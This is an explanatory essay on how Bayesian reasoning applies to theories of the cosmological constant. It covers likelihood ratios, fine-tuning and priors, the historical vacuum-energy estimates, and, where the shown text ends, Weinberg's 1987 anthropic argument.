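# Does explaining the cosmological constant count as evidence for the theories that explain it?

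## The cosmological constant, Bayes' rule and four rival explanations

The cosmological constant, written Λ (lambda), is a number in Einstein's equations of gravity that acts as an energy density of empty space. Most physicists once expected it to be exactly zero. An argument published in 1987 suggested that it was small but not zero, and in 1998 astronomers found evidence of a small positive value. Physicists have proposed several theories to explain its value, which raises the general question of how much more we should believe a theory when it explains a measured number.

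How much we should believe a theory that explains the cosmological constant depends on what it and its rivals led us to expect, and on how believable each was before anyone made the measurement. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines these two factors. How satisfying the explanation feels is a poor guide to whether the theory is true.

### What the constant does

Einstein's general relativity ties the curvature of spacetime to the matter and energy in it. When he first applied the theory to the whole universe he wanted one that stayed the same size, and ordinary matter ruled that out, because it pulls itself together. So he added a term:

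$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2} R\, g_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = 8\pi G\, T_{\mu\nu}$$

The terms in $R$ describe curvature, $T$ describes matter and energy, $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant, and $g$ is the metric, which defines distances and times. The theory does not fix the value of Λ. Einstein lost his reason for including the term when Edwin Hubble discovered that the universe is expanding. In *The Cosmological Constant*, a review written in 1999, the physicist Sean Carroll points out that the term remained a legitimate part of the equations and that only measurement could show it to be negligible.

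As early as 1934, the Belgian cosmologist Georges Lemaître associated Λ with an energy density of the vacuum, according to *One Hundred Years of the Cosmological Constant* (2017). When the Λ term is moved to the right-hand side of Einstein's field equations, with matter and energy, it behaves exactly like a substance of density $\rho_\Lambda = \Lambda/8\pi G$ that fills all of space evenly. For most purposes, "cosmological constant" and "vacuum energy" are two names for the same quantity.

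Vacuum energy accelerates the expansion of space, and Baez and Bunn (2006), in *The Meaning of Einstein's Equation*, explain why without heavy mathematics. They consider a small ball of dust grains, falling freely and at rest relative to one another. The ball begins to shrink at a rate proportional to $\rho + 3P$, where $\rho$ is the energy density inside it and $P$ is the pressure, which is multiplied by 3 because it acts in three directions of space. Dust has almost no pressure, so the sum is positive and the ball shrinks, as expected from gravity's attraction. Vacuum energy with density $\rho_\Lambda$ has a pressure of $-\rho_\Lambda$, because with any other value empty space would have a preferred state of rest. The sum is then $-2\rho_\Lambda$, which is negative, so the ball grows.

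For a universe with both matter and vacuum energy, and with $a$ standing for the size of cosmic distances relative to today, this gives

$$\frac{\ddot a}{a} = -\frac{4\pi G}{3}\left(\rho_m - 2\rho_\Lambda\right)$$

where $\ddot a$ is positive if the expansion is speeding up. Matter thins out as the universe grows: double every distance and the same matter fills eight times the volume at an eighth of the density. Vacuum energy does not thin out at all. So in a universe that keeps expanding, even a tiny positive Λ wins eventually. The expansion slows while matter dominates, and then it accelerates.

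Cortês, Lahav and Liddle (2026), in *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)*, a standard reference compilation, put the cosmological constant's share of the universe's energy density at 0.685 ± 0.007 and the share of matter, most of it dark matter, at 0.315. Newer data shift these to 0.700 and 0.300, so the constant's share is a little over twice that of matter. Both pairs of figures assume that the energy of empty space is constant, but dropping that assumption changes them little. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) gives a matter share of about 0.303 to 0.306 with a constant and 0.311 to 0.316 without one. On the 0.685 figure, the universe's expansion began to accelerate when cosmic distances were about 61 per cent of their present size.

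The cosmological constant corresponds to a tiny density, about $6 \times 10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre, or the mass of three or four hydrogen atoms in each cubic metre. Naive estimates from particle physics are too high by some 120 orders of magnitude.

*Dark energy* means whatever makes the universe's expansion accelerate, and the cosmological constant is the simplest candidate. There are hints that dark energy changes over time, which a true constant could not do, but Cortês and colleagues judge these hints "not securely established".

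### Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Write $P(H)$ for the credence in a hypothesis before some piece of evidence $E$ comes in (the *prior*) and $P(H \mid E)$ for the credence afterwards (the *posterior*). Bayes' rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The *likelihood*, $P(E \mid H)$, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. People often confuse it with the posterior, and the two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures for 2000. That year, 57 per cent of the people who died were at least 75 years old, but only about 8 per cent of the people who were at least 75 died.

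The denominator $P(E)$ is the overall probability of the evidence. It is calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior and adding the results over all possible hypotheses, which is hard because nobody can list them all. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, an essay on how scientists judge theories, Carroll (2018) allows for an extra entry, "some theory we haven't thought of yet". This *catch-all hypothesis* completes the list, but it has a drawback, which is explained after the other hypotheses are introduced.

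Priors are often distrusted because they look like prejudice. Carroll defends them by comparing general relativity with a theory that adds one stipulation to it, that gravity turns repulsive in the year 2100. Every observation so far fits the two theories equally well, and a future observation could refute either, yet no sensible physicist gives them the same credence. The difference in credence must come from something other than fit, mostly simplicity. The example shows that priors are unavoidable, but physicists can still disagree about them in harder cases, as they do with the cosmological constant.

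For comparing two hypotheses there is a handier version of the rule, in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The troublesome $P(E)$ has cancelled out. The first fraction on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, is the only term that depends on the evidence. If it equals 1, the odds don't change, however well both theories explain the data.

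### Confirmed and still probably false

Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and a certain measurement is ten times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9 per cent.

The measurement made the theory about nine times as credible as before, but it still has about a 91 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 theories of this sort, of which 100 are true. If a true theory has a 50 per cent chance of matching the measurement and a false one has a 5 per cent chance, then on average 50 true theories and 495 false ones will match. Most of the matching theories are false because there were far more false theories to begin with.

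Philosophers use the word *confirmation* for any rise in credence, however small. In everyday speech, confirming something means establishing it, and Carroll complains that this double meaning has caused trouble in debates over theories that are hard to test. Mistaking a large rise in credence for a high credence is called the base-rate fallacy. In the example, the measurement would have had to favour the theory by 99 to 1 just to bring it to even odds.

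Likelihood ratios from independent results multiply, so two ratios of 10 combine to 100, which would lift the same theory from 1 per cent to just over 50. Measuring the same constant again does not provide a second independent result, because every theory that allowed for the first reading leads us to expect that the second will agree with it. The repeat may make us surer of the number, but it adds almost nothing to the case for one explanation of the number over another. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an online essay about the preconditions for using the rule, lists this sort of double-counting among the mistakes that are easy to make.

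### Theories with an adjustable number

Some theories do not predict a single value. They contain a parameter, call it $\theta$, that could be set to fit almost anything. The likelihood of such a theory is an average over all the settings, weighted by how plausible the theory made each setting before the measurement:

$$P(E \mid H) = \int P(E \mid \theta, H)\; p(\theta \mid H)\; d\theta$$

This average is the *marginal likelihood*, and comparing theories by it can give a different result from comparing their best fits. Suppose theory A allows a constant to take any whole-number value from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, while theory B allows only the values from 1 to 10, also equally likely. The measured value is 7. Both theories can fit this perfectly, so comparing their best fits doesn't separate them. But the probability of a 7 was 1 in 1,000 on A and 1 in 10 on B, so the likelihood ratio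 is 100 to 1 in favour of B. Theory B was also riskier, because a measurement of 640 would have refuted it, while A would have fitted 640 as well as it fits 7.

Cortês and colleagues describe Bayesian model comparison in cosmology as a tension between how predictive a model is and how well it can fit the data. The philosophers Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk make the same point without the formula in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2023). They distinguish theories that keep succeeding as the data improve, because their underlying physics is right, from theories that fit only because they are flexible.

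The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the weighting $p(\theta \mid H)$. A defender of A could argue that the natural range was only 1 to 50, which would reduce B's advantage from 100 to 5, and no measurement settles who is right about the range. Much of the argument over Λ is about choices like this.

### Why evidence cannot favour a theory whichever way it turns out

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their trials worked. If the accused had led a wicked life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good one, that proved it too, since witches take care to appear virtuous. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, uses the case to explain a simple consequence of the probability rules:

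$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not-}E)\,P(\text{not-}E)$$

The prior equals the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome. So if one of two outcomes would raise the credence, the other must lower it. For example, if a wicked life is evidence of witchcraft, a good life must be evidence against it.

The two shifts need not be the same size. In the example with the 10,000 theories, a match had a chance of about 5.5 per cent and raised the credence from 1 per cent to 9.2 per cent. A mismatch would have lowered it to about 0.5 per cent. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 1 per cent. Conversely, someone already confident in a theory can expect a small boost from a successful test, but an unexpected failure would greatly lower their confidence.

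Anyone who counts a nonzero cosmological constant as support for a theory must also accept that a value of zero would have been evidence against it. If the theory would have fit a value of zero equally well, the likelihood ratio was 1 and the discovery does not support it.

### The four explanations

In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll sorts the possible accounts of the constant into four broad groups:

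1. Some mechanism makes the constant exactly zero.
2. Some mechanism makes it small but not zero.
3. No mechanism makes it small; it is small by chance.
4. It takes different values in different regions of a multiverse, and observers exist only where it is small.

Each of these covers many more specific theories, and they differ a good deal in how definite they are.

Explanation (1) makes the most precise prediction, because it allows only one value for the constant. A physicist who holds it might hope for an undiscovered symmetry that makes all the contributions to the vacuum energy cancel.

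Explanation (2) is less specific than it looks. A formula relating Λ to other measurable constants would make its likelihood easy to work out, but nobody has one. The explanation is therefore only an expectation that some mechanism exists, and estimating its likelihood requires guessing which small values an unknown mechanism would tend to produce.

Under (3), several large and apparently unrelated contributions to the vacuum energy, some positive and some negative, happen to add up to almost zero. In his earlier review, Carroll wrote that nothing stands in the way of this "other than the fact that it seems ridiculous". How improbable it is depends on the range of values that Λ could have had, so the marginal likelihood is the appropriate measure.

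Explanation (4) also has no mechanism that picks out the small value, but it assumes many draws instead of one. A *multiverse* here is a collection of regions, mostly too far away ever to observe, in which quantities such as Λ differ. If Λ is large and positive, space expands too fast for galaxies to form, and if it is large and negative, the region collapses early. Observers can therefore measure only values in the narrow range that allows them to exist, a restriction known as *anthropic selection*. Calculating a likelihood for (4) requires specifying how often each value occurs across the multiverse, how many observers each value allows, and a rule for treating ourselves as one observer among all of them. All three are disputed. Being unable to observe the other regions does not in itself prevent the calculation, because the hypothesis has to assign a probability to the value we measure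 here.

Koberinski and colleagues list six options, two of which reveal gaps in Carroll's four. One is that Λ is simply a constant of nature, like Newton's $G$, and needs no explanation. They compare it to the number of planets in the solar system, which astronomers long ago stopped trying to derive from first principles. Carroll's group (3) is the closest match, but "by chance" implies a spread of possible values, and a defender of the plain constant can coherently decline to supply one. The hypothesis then has no likelihood, so the measurement can't count for or against it.

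Their other awkward case is that something besides Λ causes the acceleration, such as a new field or a flaw in general relativity at very large distances. Carroll sets this aside for convenience and treats a constant and a slowly changing dark energy as one. The simplification is harmless for many purposes, but it obscures a possibility relevant to (1), that the constant itself could still be exactly zero if something else causes the acceleration.

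The catch-all is the possibility that the true theory is one nobody has proposed. Its likelihood is the probability of a small positive Λ given that every theory on the list is false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that likelihoods of this kind can almost never be calculated. Explanation (2) has a milder version of this problem, because it relies on a mechanism nobody has described, which is close to being an unproposed theory.

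The odds form avoids part of the problem. Evidence can shift the odds between (1) and (4), or between any other pair on the list, without anyone assigning a number to the catch-all. But the odds form alone cannot yield a final credence in any of them. A posterior calculated among the four is only an upper limit, because some credence must go to the catch-all. Suppose the evidence leaves one explanation with 80 per cent of the credence divided among the four. A physicist who reserves 40 per cent of their total credence for theories not yet invented should give that explanation a credence of 48 per cent. Another physicist, who accepts the same 80 per cent but reserves 90 per cent for unknown theories, should give it 8 per cent.

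## Before 1987: the fine-tuning problem and the belief that the constant was zero

By the 1980s hardly any particle physicist believed explanation (3), that the cosmological constant is small by chance. Estimates of the energy of empty space are far too large, so a small constant would require a cancellation that is almost impossible by chance. Most physicists hoped for explanation (1), a mechanism that makes the constant exactly zero, although nobody had found one.

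### Why empty space should have energy

According to quantum mechanics, a weight on a spring can never be perfectly still, because it would then have a definite position and a definite momentum at the same time, which violates Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. An oscillator that vibrates ν (nu) times a second always has an energy of at least ½hν, where h is Planck's constant. Max Planck proposed this *zero-point energy* in 1911, and Werner Heisenberg derived it from the new quantum mechanics in 1925, according to the history *Preludes to dark energy* (2011).

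A field, such as the electromagnetic field, behaves like a collection of oscillators, one for each wave that could travel through space. Each wave contributes its zero-point energy even when the field is otherwise empty. The number of possible waves in a given volume grows as the cube of the highest frequency included, and the energy of each wave grows in proportion to its frequency, so the total grows as the fourth power. For the electromagnetic field, the energy density is

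$$\rho_{\text{vac}} = \frac{\hbar\,\omega_{\max}^4}{8\pi^2 c^3}$$

where $\omega_{\max}$ is 2π times the highest frequency, $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$ and $c$ is the speed of light. Waves can be as short as you like, so the full sum is infinite. To get a number, a physicist has to stop counting at some maximum, the *cut-off*, and the choice matters a great deal, since doubling the cut-off multiplies the answer by 16.

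The German chemist Walther Nernst made the first such estimate in 1916. He included frequencies up to $10^{20}$ vibrations a second and found that empty space should have a density of about 150 grams per cubic centimetre, but he ignored general relativity and did not consider how this energy would affect the universe. Wilhelm Lenz considered its effect in 1926. In Einstein's static universe a higher density means a smaller radius, and Lenz concluded that the world "would not reach even to the moon". *One Hundred Years of the Cosmological Constant* notes that the remark is usually attributed to Wolfgang Pauli, who did a similar calculation but never published it. In *The history of the cosmological constant problem*, Straumann (2002) describes checking Pauli's claim as a student. With a cut-off at the classical radius of the electron, he got a universe with a radius of about 31 kilometres.

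Pauli responded in 1933 by leaving the zero-point energy of empty space out of the theory, because experience showed that it had no gravitational effect. This omission doesn't affect laboratory experiments, because particle physics depends only on differences in energy. Gravity, however, responds to all energy. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Yakov Zel'dovich returned to the problem and pointed out that even if something cancels the zero-point energies exactly, the gravitational attraction among the quantum fluctuations should leave a remainder. According to Straumann, this remainder exceeds the observational limit by nine powers of ten even with a cut-off of 1 GeV, roughly the energy in a proton's mass.

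### From 120 powers of ten to about 60

Even basic observations show that the constant's actual value is small. A large positive constant would put a horizon close around us, and a large negative one would make the universe collapse early. Bousso (2007), in *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant*, remarks that knowing the world is older than 5,000 years and larger than Belgium is enough to show this. From the fact that we can see for billions of light years, he derives a limit of about $10^{-121}$ in Planck units. A density of 1 in these units is the Planck density, at which physicists expect quantum effects to change gravity.

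If quantum field theory holds up to the Planck energy, about $10^{19}$ GeV, the vacuum energy should be about 1 in Planck units. This exceeds what observations allow by the famous 120 powers of ten. The mismatch is smaller if the theory is trusted only up to a lower energy. For a cut-off of 100 GeV, which experiments have explored thoroughly, Bousso estimates a vacuum energy of $10^{-68}$.

Supersymmetry, a proposed theory that pairs every type of particle with a partner, gives a reason to stop the sum of zero-point energies early. The zero-point energies of partners have opposite signs, and would cancel completely if the partners had equal masses. The masses can't be equal, because experiments would then have found the electron's partner long ago. But if the symmetry applies above roughly 1,000 GeV, most of the contribution from higher energies disappears and about $10^{-64}$ remains. Polchinski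 (2016), in *Why trust a theory?*, gives the reduction in round figures as from $10^{120}$ to $10^{60}$.

Some contributions to the vacuum energy hardly depend on the cut-off. As the early universe cooled, the Higgs field settled into its present state, and by Bousso's estimate the vacuum energy dropped by about $10^{-67}$. That drop is about $10^{54}$ times the limit on the vacuum energy today.

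### Fine-tuning as a small likelihood

General relativity and quantum theory can be reconciled with the observations. Einstein's equations allow a constant of any size, usually called the *bare* constant, and astronomers measure the sum of this constant and all the quantum contributions. The sum can be tiny if the bare constant is nearly equal in size to the quantum contributions and opposite in sign. Weinberg (1996), in *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, calculates that the two must cancel to 56 decimal places if the quantum contributions are cut off at 100 GeV.

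In *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life*, Barnes (2021) compares this kind of arrangement with Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets and the Sun go round the Earth. Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun. Ptolemy's model can reproduce this only by adding a rule that ties the centre of Mercury's smaller circle to the line between the Earth and the Sun. Nothing else in the model explains the rule. A model in which the planets go round the Sun doesn't need it.

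An earlier paper turns the complaint into a probability. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, treats fine-tuning as a small marginal likelihood. Suppose that a theory allows the vacuum energy to lie anywhere between $-R$ and $R$, with equal credence for equal intervals. This is a *flat prior*. The evidence $E$ is that the value lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the observational limit. Then

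$$P(E \mid \text{chance}) = \frac{2\varepsilon}{2R} = \frac{\varepsilon}{R}$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-121}$ and $R = 1$, the likelihood is $10^{-121}$. With low-energy supersymmetry, $R$ is $10^{-64}$ and the likelihood rises to $10^{-57}$.

Suppose a physicist initially favours chance over an exact zero by a million to one. If the constant is exactly zero, the evidence has a probability of 1. Even with the more generous figure for chance, the odds on chance fall from $10^6$ to $10^6 \times 10^{-57} = 10^{-51}$. She would still favour chance only if her prior odds against any mechanism for zero had been more than $10^{57}$ to 1, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence.

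A low probability counts against a theory only in comparison with a rival. When a random number generator prints 57 digits, that exact result had a probability of $10^{-57}$, but this is no cause for alarm, because no credible alternative led us to expect those particular digits. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020), a study of a similar puzzle about the mass of the Higgs particle, makes this point about naturalness in general. A theory's marginal likelihood keeps falling as data rule out more of its possible settings, so the number means little until it is compared with another theory's.

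A defender of chance also cannot solve the problem by writing the cancellation into the theory. A new theory in which the bare constant has exactly the value needed has a likelihood of 1, but Barnes shows that its prior is smaller than the original theory's by the same factor by which its likelihood is larger, so the posterior is unchanged.

### Why an exact zero seemed better than a tiny number

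The limit on Λ was strong evidence against chance, but almost no evidence about whether the constant was zero or just tiny. A mechanism of type (2) that leaves a remainder below $10^{-121}$ fits the limit as well as a mechanism of type (1) does, so the preference for zero came mainly from the priors.

Polchinski recalls that physicists "almost universally assumed" that the cosmological constant was exactly zero, and that when he took up the problem around 1980, the goal was to understand why. He later became an advocate of the multiverse, and a recollection that nearly everyone was wrong helps his case, but Bousso also calls $\Lambda = 0$ a "venerable assumption". Weinberg observes that astronomers might prefer zero for its simplicity but would accept a constant large enough to supply most of the energy in the universe. Particle physicists, by contrast, thought every nonzero value allowed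 by observations was ridiculous.

Physicists had some good reasons to believe the constant was zero. Zero is a special value in Einstein's theory, because only then can empty space be flat and unchanging. Symmetries also produce exact zeros elsewhere in physics, such as the mass of the photon. A tiny nonzero value requires a mechanism that cancels the first 120 digits and then stops, which looks like two puzzles instead of one. And a theory that predicts a single value gains support as measurements improve, if they keep agreeing with it. Barnes gives an example with a parameter that one theory fixes at 0.5 and another allows to be anything from 0 to 1. If every value within the error bars counts as equally good, a measurement of 0.45 ± 0.2 favours the fixed value by only 2.5 to 1, while a measurement of 0.50002 ± 0.00005 favours it by 10,000 to 1. Decades of observations had kept finding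 Λ consistent with zero, and they seemed to be strengthening the case for zero in the same way.

However, the gain depends on the rival. It is large against a theory that assigns equal probability to all possible values, and much smaller against a mechanism that could leave a remainder of almost any order of magnitude.

Physicists who expected the cosmological constant to be zero had no known mechanism for this and were relying on a symmetry that nobody had discovered. A widely used rule, due to the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft, counts a very small parameter as natural only if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetrical. The photon's mass meets this condition, but Straumann points out that the vacuum energy does not, since no known symmetry protects it from large quantum corrections. Unbroken supersymmetry would protect it, but if our universe is supersymmetric at all, that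 symmetry is broken.

Another popular idea was a field that adjusts itself until the vacuum energy vanishes. Weinberg examined a broad class of such proposals and found that none of them worked. Either the vacuum energy does not vanish at the field's resting point, or it would vanish at a resting point that the field does not have.

Bousso also objects that a mechanism responding to gravity could not have set the vacuum energy to within $10^{-121}$ of zero, in Planck units, in the early universe. About one second after the Big Bang, when the first atomic nuclei began to form, radiation had a density of about $10^{-88}$, and the mechanism could not have detected a vacuum energy much smaller than that. If the universe had instead started with a vacuum energy of zero, the drop of $10^{-67}$ as the Higgs field settled would have made the value negative, and the universe would have collapsed when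 it was about $10^{-10}$ seconds old.

Attempts to obtain an exact zero continue. *Vacuum energy in effective field theory of general relativity* (2025) uses a version of Einstein's theory with quantum corrections and starts from flat empty space. Requiring the theory to be consistent fixes the same value for the constant in the equations as requiring the vacuum energy to vanish, and the total is then exactly zero. The result is neat, but it assumes a flat background, and flat empty space already requires a total of zero. It does little to explain why the real universe should be built on that background.

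### Hawking, Coleman and the peak at zero

The boldest attempts to derive zero came from quantum cosmology, which applies quantum mechanics to the universe as a whole. In *The Cosmological Constant Is Probably Zero* (1984), Stephen Hawking introduced an extra field that lets the constant take many values, so that the quantum state of the universe is a mixture of possibilities with different Λ. He then calculated their relative weights, which for positive values are roughly

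$$P(\Lambda) \propto \exp\left(\frac{3\pi}{G\Lambda}\right)$$

in units where $\hbar$ and $c$ are 1. As Λ shrinks towards zero, the exponent grows without limit. At the observational limit it is already about $4 \times 10^{120}$, and a constant half that size has twice the exponent. Almost all of the probability piles up next to zero.

Sidney Coleman's version, in *Why There Is Nothing Rather Than Something* (1988), did not need the extra field. He considered wormholes, microscopic tubes that connect distant parts of spacetime, and argued that their effect is to make the constants of nature uncertain. The wormholes also link our universe to any number of others, and summing over all of these turns the exponential into an exponential of an exponential:

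$$P(\Lambda) \propto \exp\left[\exp\left(\frac{3\pi}{G\Lambda}\right)\right]$$

Unlike explanation (1), this would have given a reason for a zero constant drawn from physics that theorists were already studying. It would also have made a risky prediction, because a clearly nonzero constant would have been very strong evidence against it.

Both calculations rely on a sum over possible spacetimes in which time is an imaginary number. This method works well for ordinary quantum fields, but for gravity the sum does not converge, and the answer depends on how a physicist makes it converge. Willy Fischler, Igor Klebanov, Polchinski and Leonard Susskind challenged Coleman's argument in 1989. By 1996 Weinberg treated the peak as disputed and assumed instead that the distribution of values is smooth near zero. Without the peak, a theory in which Λ takes many values is no longer an example of explanation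 (1) and becomes a starting point for explanation (4).

### Where the flat prior comes from

The case against chance depends on how a physicist spreads credence over the possible values. Barnes defends the two choices that produce the figure of $10^{-121}$. He ends the range at the Planck density because the theories stop working there. A single particle with the Planck mass would be its own black hole, and nobody knows how to describe one. He spreads credence evenly within the range to represent ignorance, and he considers this generous to small values because the quantum contributions would justify putting more credence near the top.

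But a prior that is even in one quantity is uneven in another. A density can be written as the fourth power of an energy, and someone could just as well spread credence evenly over the energy. She could also spread it evenly over the logarithm, so that each power of ten gets the same share. *Axion Cosmology* (2015) recommends a logarithmic prior for energy scales that are completely unknown. For a positive vacuum energy, the probability of a value below $10^{-121}$ is then as follows:

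| Credence spread evenly over | Range up to the Planck density | Range up to the supersymmetric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| the density | $10^{-121}$ | $10^{-57}$ |
| the energy scale | $6 \times 10^{-31}$ | $6 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| the logarithm of the density, down to $10^{-200}$ | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Under the logarithmic prior, the fine-tuning problem disappears, and a small value needs no mechanism to explain it. The lower end of the prior's range is arbitrary, but lowering it only makes a small value more probable.

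A logarithmic prior needs a justification too, and some quantities have one. *Axion Cosmology* gives the example of axions, hypothetical light particles. In string theory, their masses depend exponentially on the shape of the extra dimensions, so an even spread of shapes gives an even spread in the logarithms of the masses. The vacuum energy, by contrast, is a sum of large, unrelated terms, some positive and some negative. If the quantum contributions add up to 1 in Planck units, the bare constant must lie within $10^{-121}$ of $-1$, and a logarithmic prior does not favour values in that range. If the size of the bare constant is spread evenly over 200 powers of ten, with either sign equally likely, the probability of a sufficient cancellation is about $2 \times 10^{-124}$, which is lower than with the flat prior. For chance to remain a plausible explanation, the logarithmic prior has to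 apply to the total, which amounts to assuming that the separate terms are somehow correlated.

This reply seems right to the extent that the large terms are real. The prior for the total only has to lack a spike near zero, and a sum of unrelated terms gives no reason to expect one.

Physicists can also describe the tuning without a prior. *The Hierarchy Problem* discusses measures of sensitivity, which compare the percentage change in a result with the percentage change in the input. If the bare constant is about 1 in Planck units and changes by 1 per cent, the total changes by $10^{119}$ times the observational limit. A sensitivity can show that an arrangement is delicate, but it cannot be used as a probability in Bayes' rule.

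The width of the prior range also matters. *Bayesian analysis and naturalness of (Next-to-)Minimal Supersymmetric Models* (2017) notes that good data usually outweigh the prior when physicists estimate a parameter within a theory, but not when they compare whole theories. An extreme example is an exercise in *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017), which assumes modern data that put the constant 14 standard errors away from zero, far beyond the five that particle physicists require for a discovery. With a flat prior that extends to $10^{120}$ times the observed value, the comparison still favours exactly zero, by a factor of about $10^{78}$ on the exercise's own inputs (the printed answer, $10^{88}$, is a slip). The constant would have to be about 23 standard errors from zero for the two hypotheses to be equally favoured. If the range is restricted to values that permit galaxies, the comparison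 favours a nonzero constant.

No astronomer would conclude from such data that the constant is zero. The exercise compares only two hypotheses: an exact zero, which the data contradict, and a chance value, which was extremely improbable from the start. When both do this badly, the natural conclusion is that some other hypothesis is true.

### Whether a constant can have a probability

Some philosophers doubt that the probabilities mean anything. We can measure only one universe, and no random draw set its constants. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup argued in 2001 that if a constant could have any value from zero to infinity, with no value favoured, the probabilities cannot add up to 1. Mark Colyvan, Jay Garfield and Graham Priest added in 2005 that any finite range then has a probability of zero, so a narrow range is no less probable than a wide one.

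Barnes accepts the mathematics but replies that it would undermine more than fine-tuning arguments. A theory with a free parameter needs a prior over that parameter to predict data, so if no such prior can exist, Bayesian methods can't test the theory, which is a more serious problem than fine-tuning. For the vacuum energy, the Planck density makes the range of possible values finite anyway. This doesn't settle the shape of the prior, and Barnes admits that how to choose priors is an unsolved research problem.

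The philosopher Hans Halvorson has objected on other grounds. In his example, an urn holds 1 yellow ball and 99 purple ones, and the credence in drawing yellow should be 1 per cent, however the balls got there. He argues that the laws of nature likewise determine how probable a set of constants is, and that a deeper theory cannot improve on that probability. But the contents of an urn do not determine how anyone draws from it. Barnes supposes a 50 per cent chance that the person drawing ignores colour, and a 25 per cent chance each that they want yellow or purple. If the urn is transparent, the credence in yellow rises to about 25 per cent. The figure of 1 per cent assumed that the draw ignores colour. A flat prior over the constants is the same kind of assumption, and it describes a state of ignorance rather than how universes arise.

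This answers the charge that the probabilities are meaningless, but if the flat prior only describes ignorance, a person who declines to adopt it has made no mistake. Koberinski and colleagues take this position, arguing that cosmology needs some assumptions that nobody can prove, such as that we do not occupy a special place in the universe, but that appeals to naturalness have no comparable justification. The fine-tuning argument does not apply to a physicist who treats Λ as a constant of nature with no spread of possible values.

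### Whether to trust the estimate

The most serious challenge is to the physics behind the estimate, which comes from *effective field theory*. In this approach, a theory holds up to a certain energy, called the cut-off, and something unknown takes over above it. The approach has an excellent record, and *Aspects of Infrared Non-local Modifications of General Relativity* (2015) explains how it gives the cut-off a physical meaning, as the energy where new particles or new laws appear. It also notes that whether the same reasoning applies to vacuum energy is a further question. No experiment has confirmed an effective field theory's prediction of the total energy of empty space. The one prediction astronomers can check is wrong by at least 50 powers of ten, and *The Utility of Quantum Field Theory* treats this failure as a likely sign that the approach breaks down for gravity.

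Such doubts are as old as the problem. According to *The Quantum Vacuum and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, Pauli noted that nothing can emit, absorb or scatter zero-point energy, and Niels Bohr wondered whether positive and negative contributions might cancel. More recently, *Remarks on the formulation of the cosmological constant/dark energy problems* (2005) objected that physicists identify Λ with vacuum energy because the two have the same mathematical form, without a theory that unites them. *Reformulation of the Cosmological Constant Problem* (2019) criticised the use of an average energy for the vacuum, which treats a fluctuating quantum system as if it were classical.

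The figure of 120 powers of ten comes from a simple cut-off on wavelengths, which conflicts with relativity because it gives the vacuum the pressure of radiation instead of the negative pressure that vacuum energy must have. *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About The Cosmological Constant Problem* (2012) gives a more careful calculation that respects relativity. In such calculations, each field contributes roughly the fourth power of its particle's mass, and the heaviest known particles have masses of 100 to 200 GeV. This reduces the mismatch to about 55 powers of ten, which is still enormous.

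Bousso also argues against the suggestion that the problem will vanish once physicists understand quantum gravity, because it already arises at energies where quantum field theory and general relativity both work well. Fluctuations of the electron field up to only 1 MeV, a thousandth of a GeV, should by themselves curl up the universe to a size of about a million kilometres, and general relativity is reliable at that scale. Quantum fluctuations also affect the energy levels of atoms, and experiments with falling bodies show that their contribution to ordinary matter has weight, to at least one part in a million. Anyone who claims that fluctuations in the vacuum have no weight must therefore explain why fluctuations gravitate inside matter but not outside it, which is awkward, though not impossible.

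These replies make the estimate hard to dismiss, but they cannot make anyone certain of it to 57 decimal places, and the likelihood has to reflect that. Suppose a physicist is 99 per cent confident that the vacuum has large contributions of the kind described. She gives 1 per cent to the possibility that it has none, in which case she thinks that a constant below the limit had a 10 per cent chance without any mechanism. Her likelihood for a small value without a mechanism is then

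$$0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 10^{-57} \approx 0.001$$

The evidence now favours an exact zero by 1,000 to 1 rather than $10^{57}$ to 1. Nearly all of the remaining 0.001 comes from the case in which there were no large terms to cancel. An accidental cancellation of large terms is as improbable as before, but a small constant with no mechanism behind it is now only unlikely, to a degree that depends almost entirely on how much she trusts the estimate.

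## 1987 to 1997: predicting the constant from the conditions for galaxies

In 1987, few physicists supported explanation (4), a multiverse with observers only where the cosmological constant is small, and it made no numerical prediction. That year Weinberg calculated how large a positive constant could be before it stopped galaxies from forming. He argued that if explanation (4) is why we see a small constant, its value should not be far below this limit. In 1997, shortly before the supernova results of 1998, he and two colleagues turned the limit into a probability for every positive value.

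### A limit from the existence of galaxies

Galaxies grew from regions of the early universe that were slightly denser than their surroundings. The extra gravity in such a region slows its expansion until it stops and the region collapses. But as matter spreads out, the repulsion from a positive cosmological constant eventually exceeds its gravity, and a region that has not begun to collapse by then never will. In *Anthropic bound on the cosmological constant* (1987), Weinberg argued that in a universe that does not collapse again, the existence of observers limits the constant only by requiring it to be small enough for galaxies to form.

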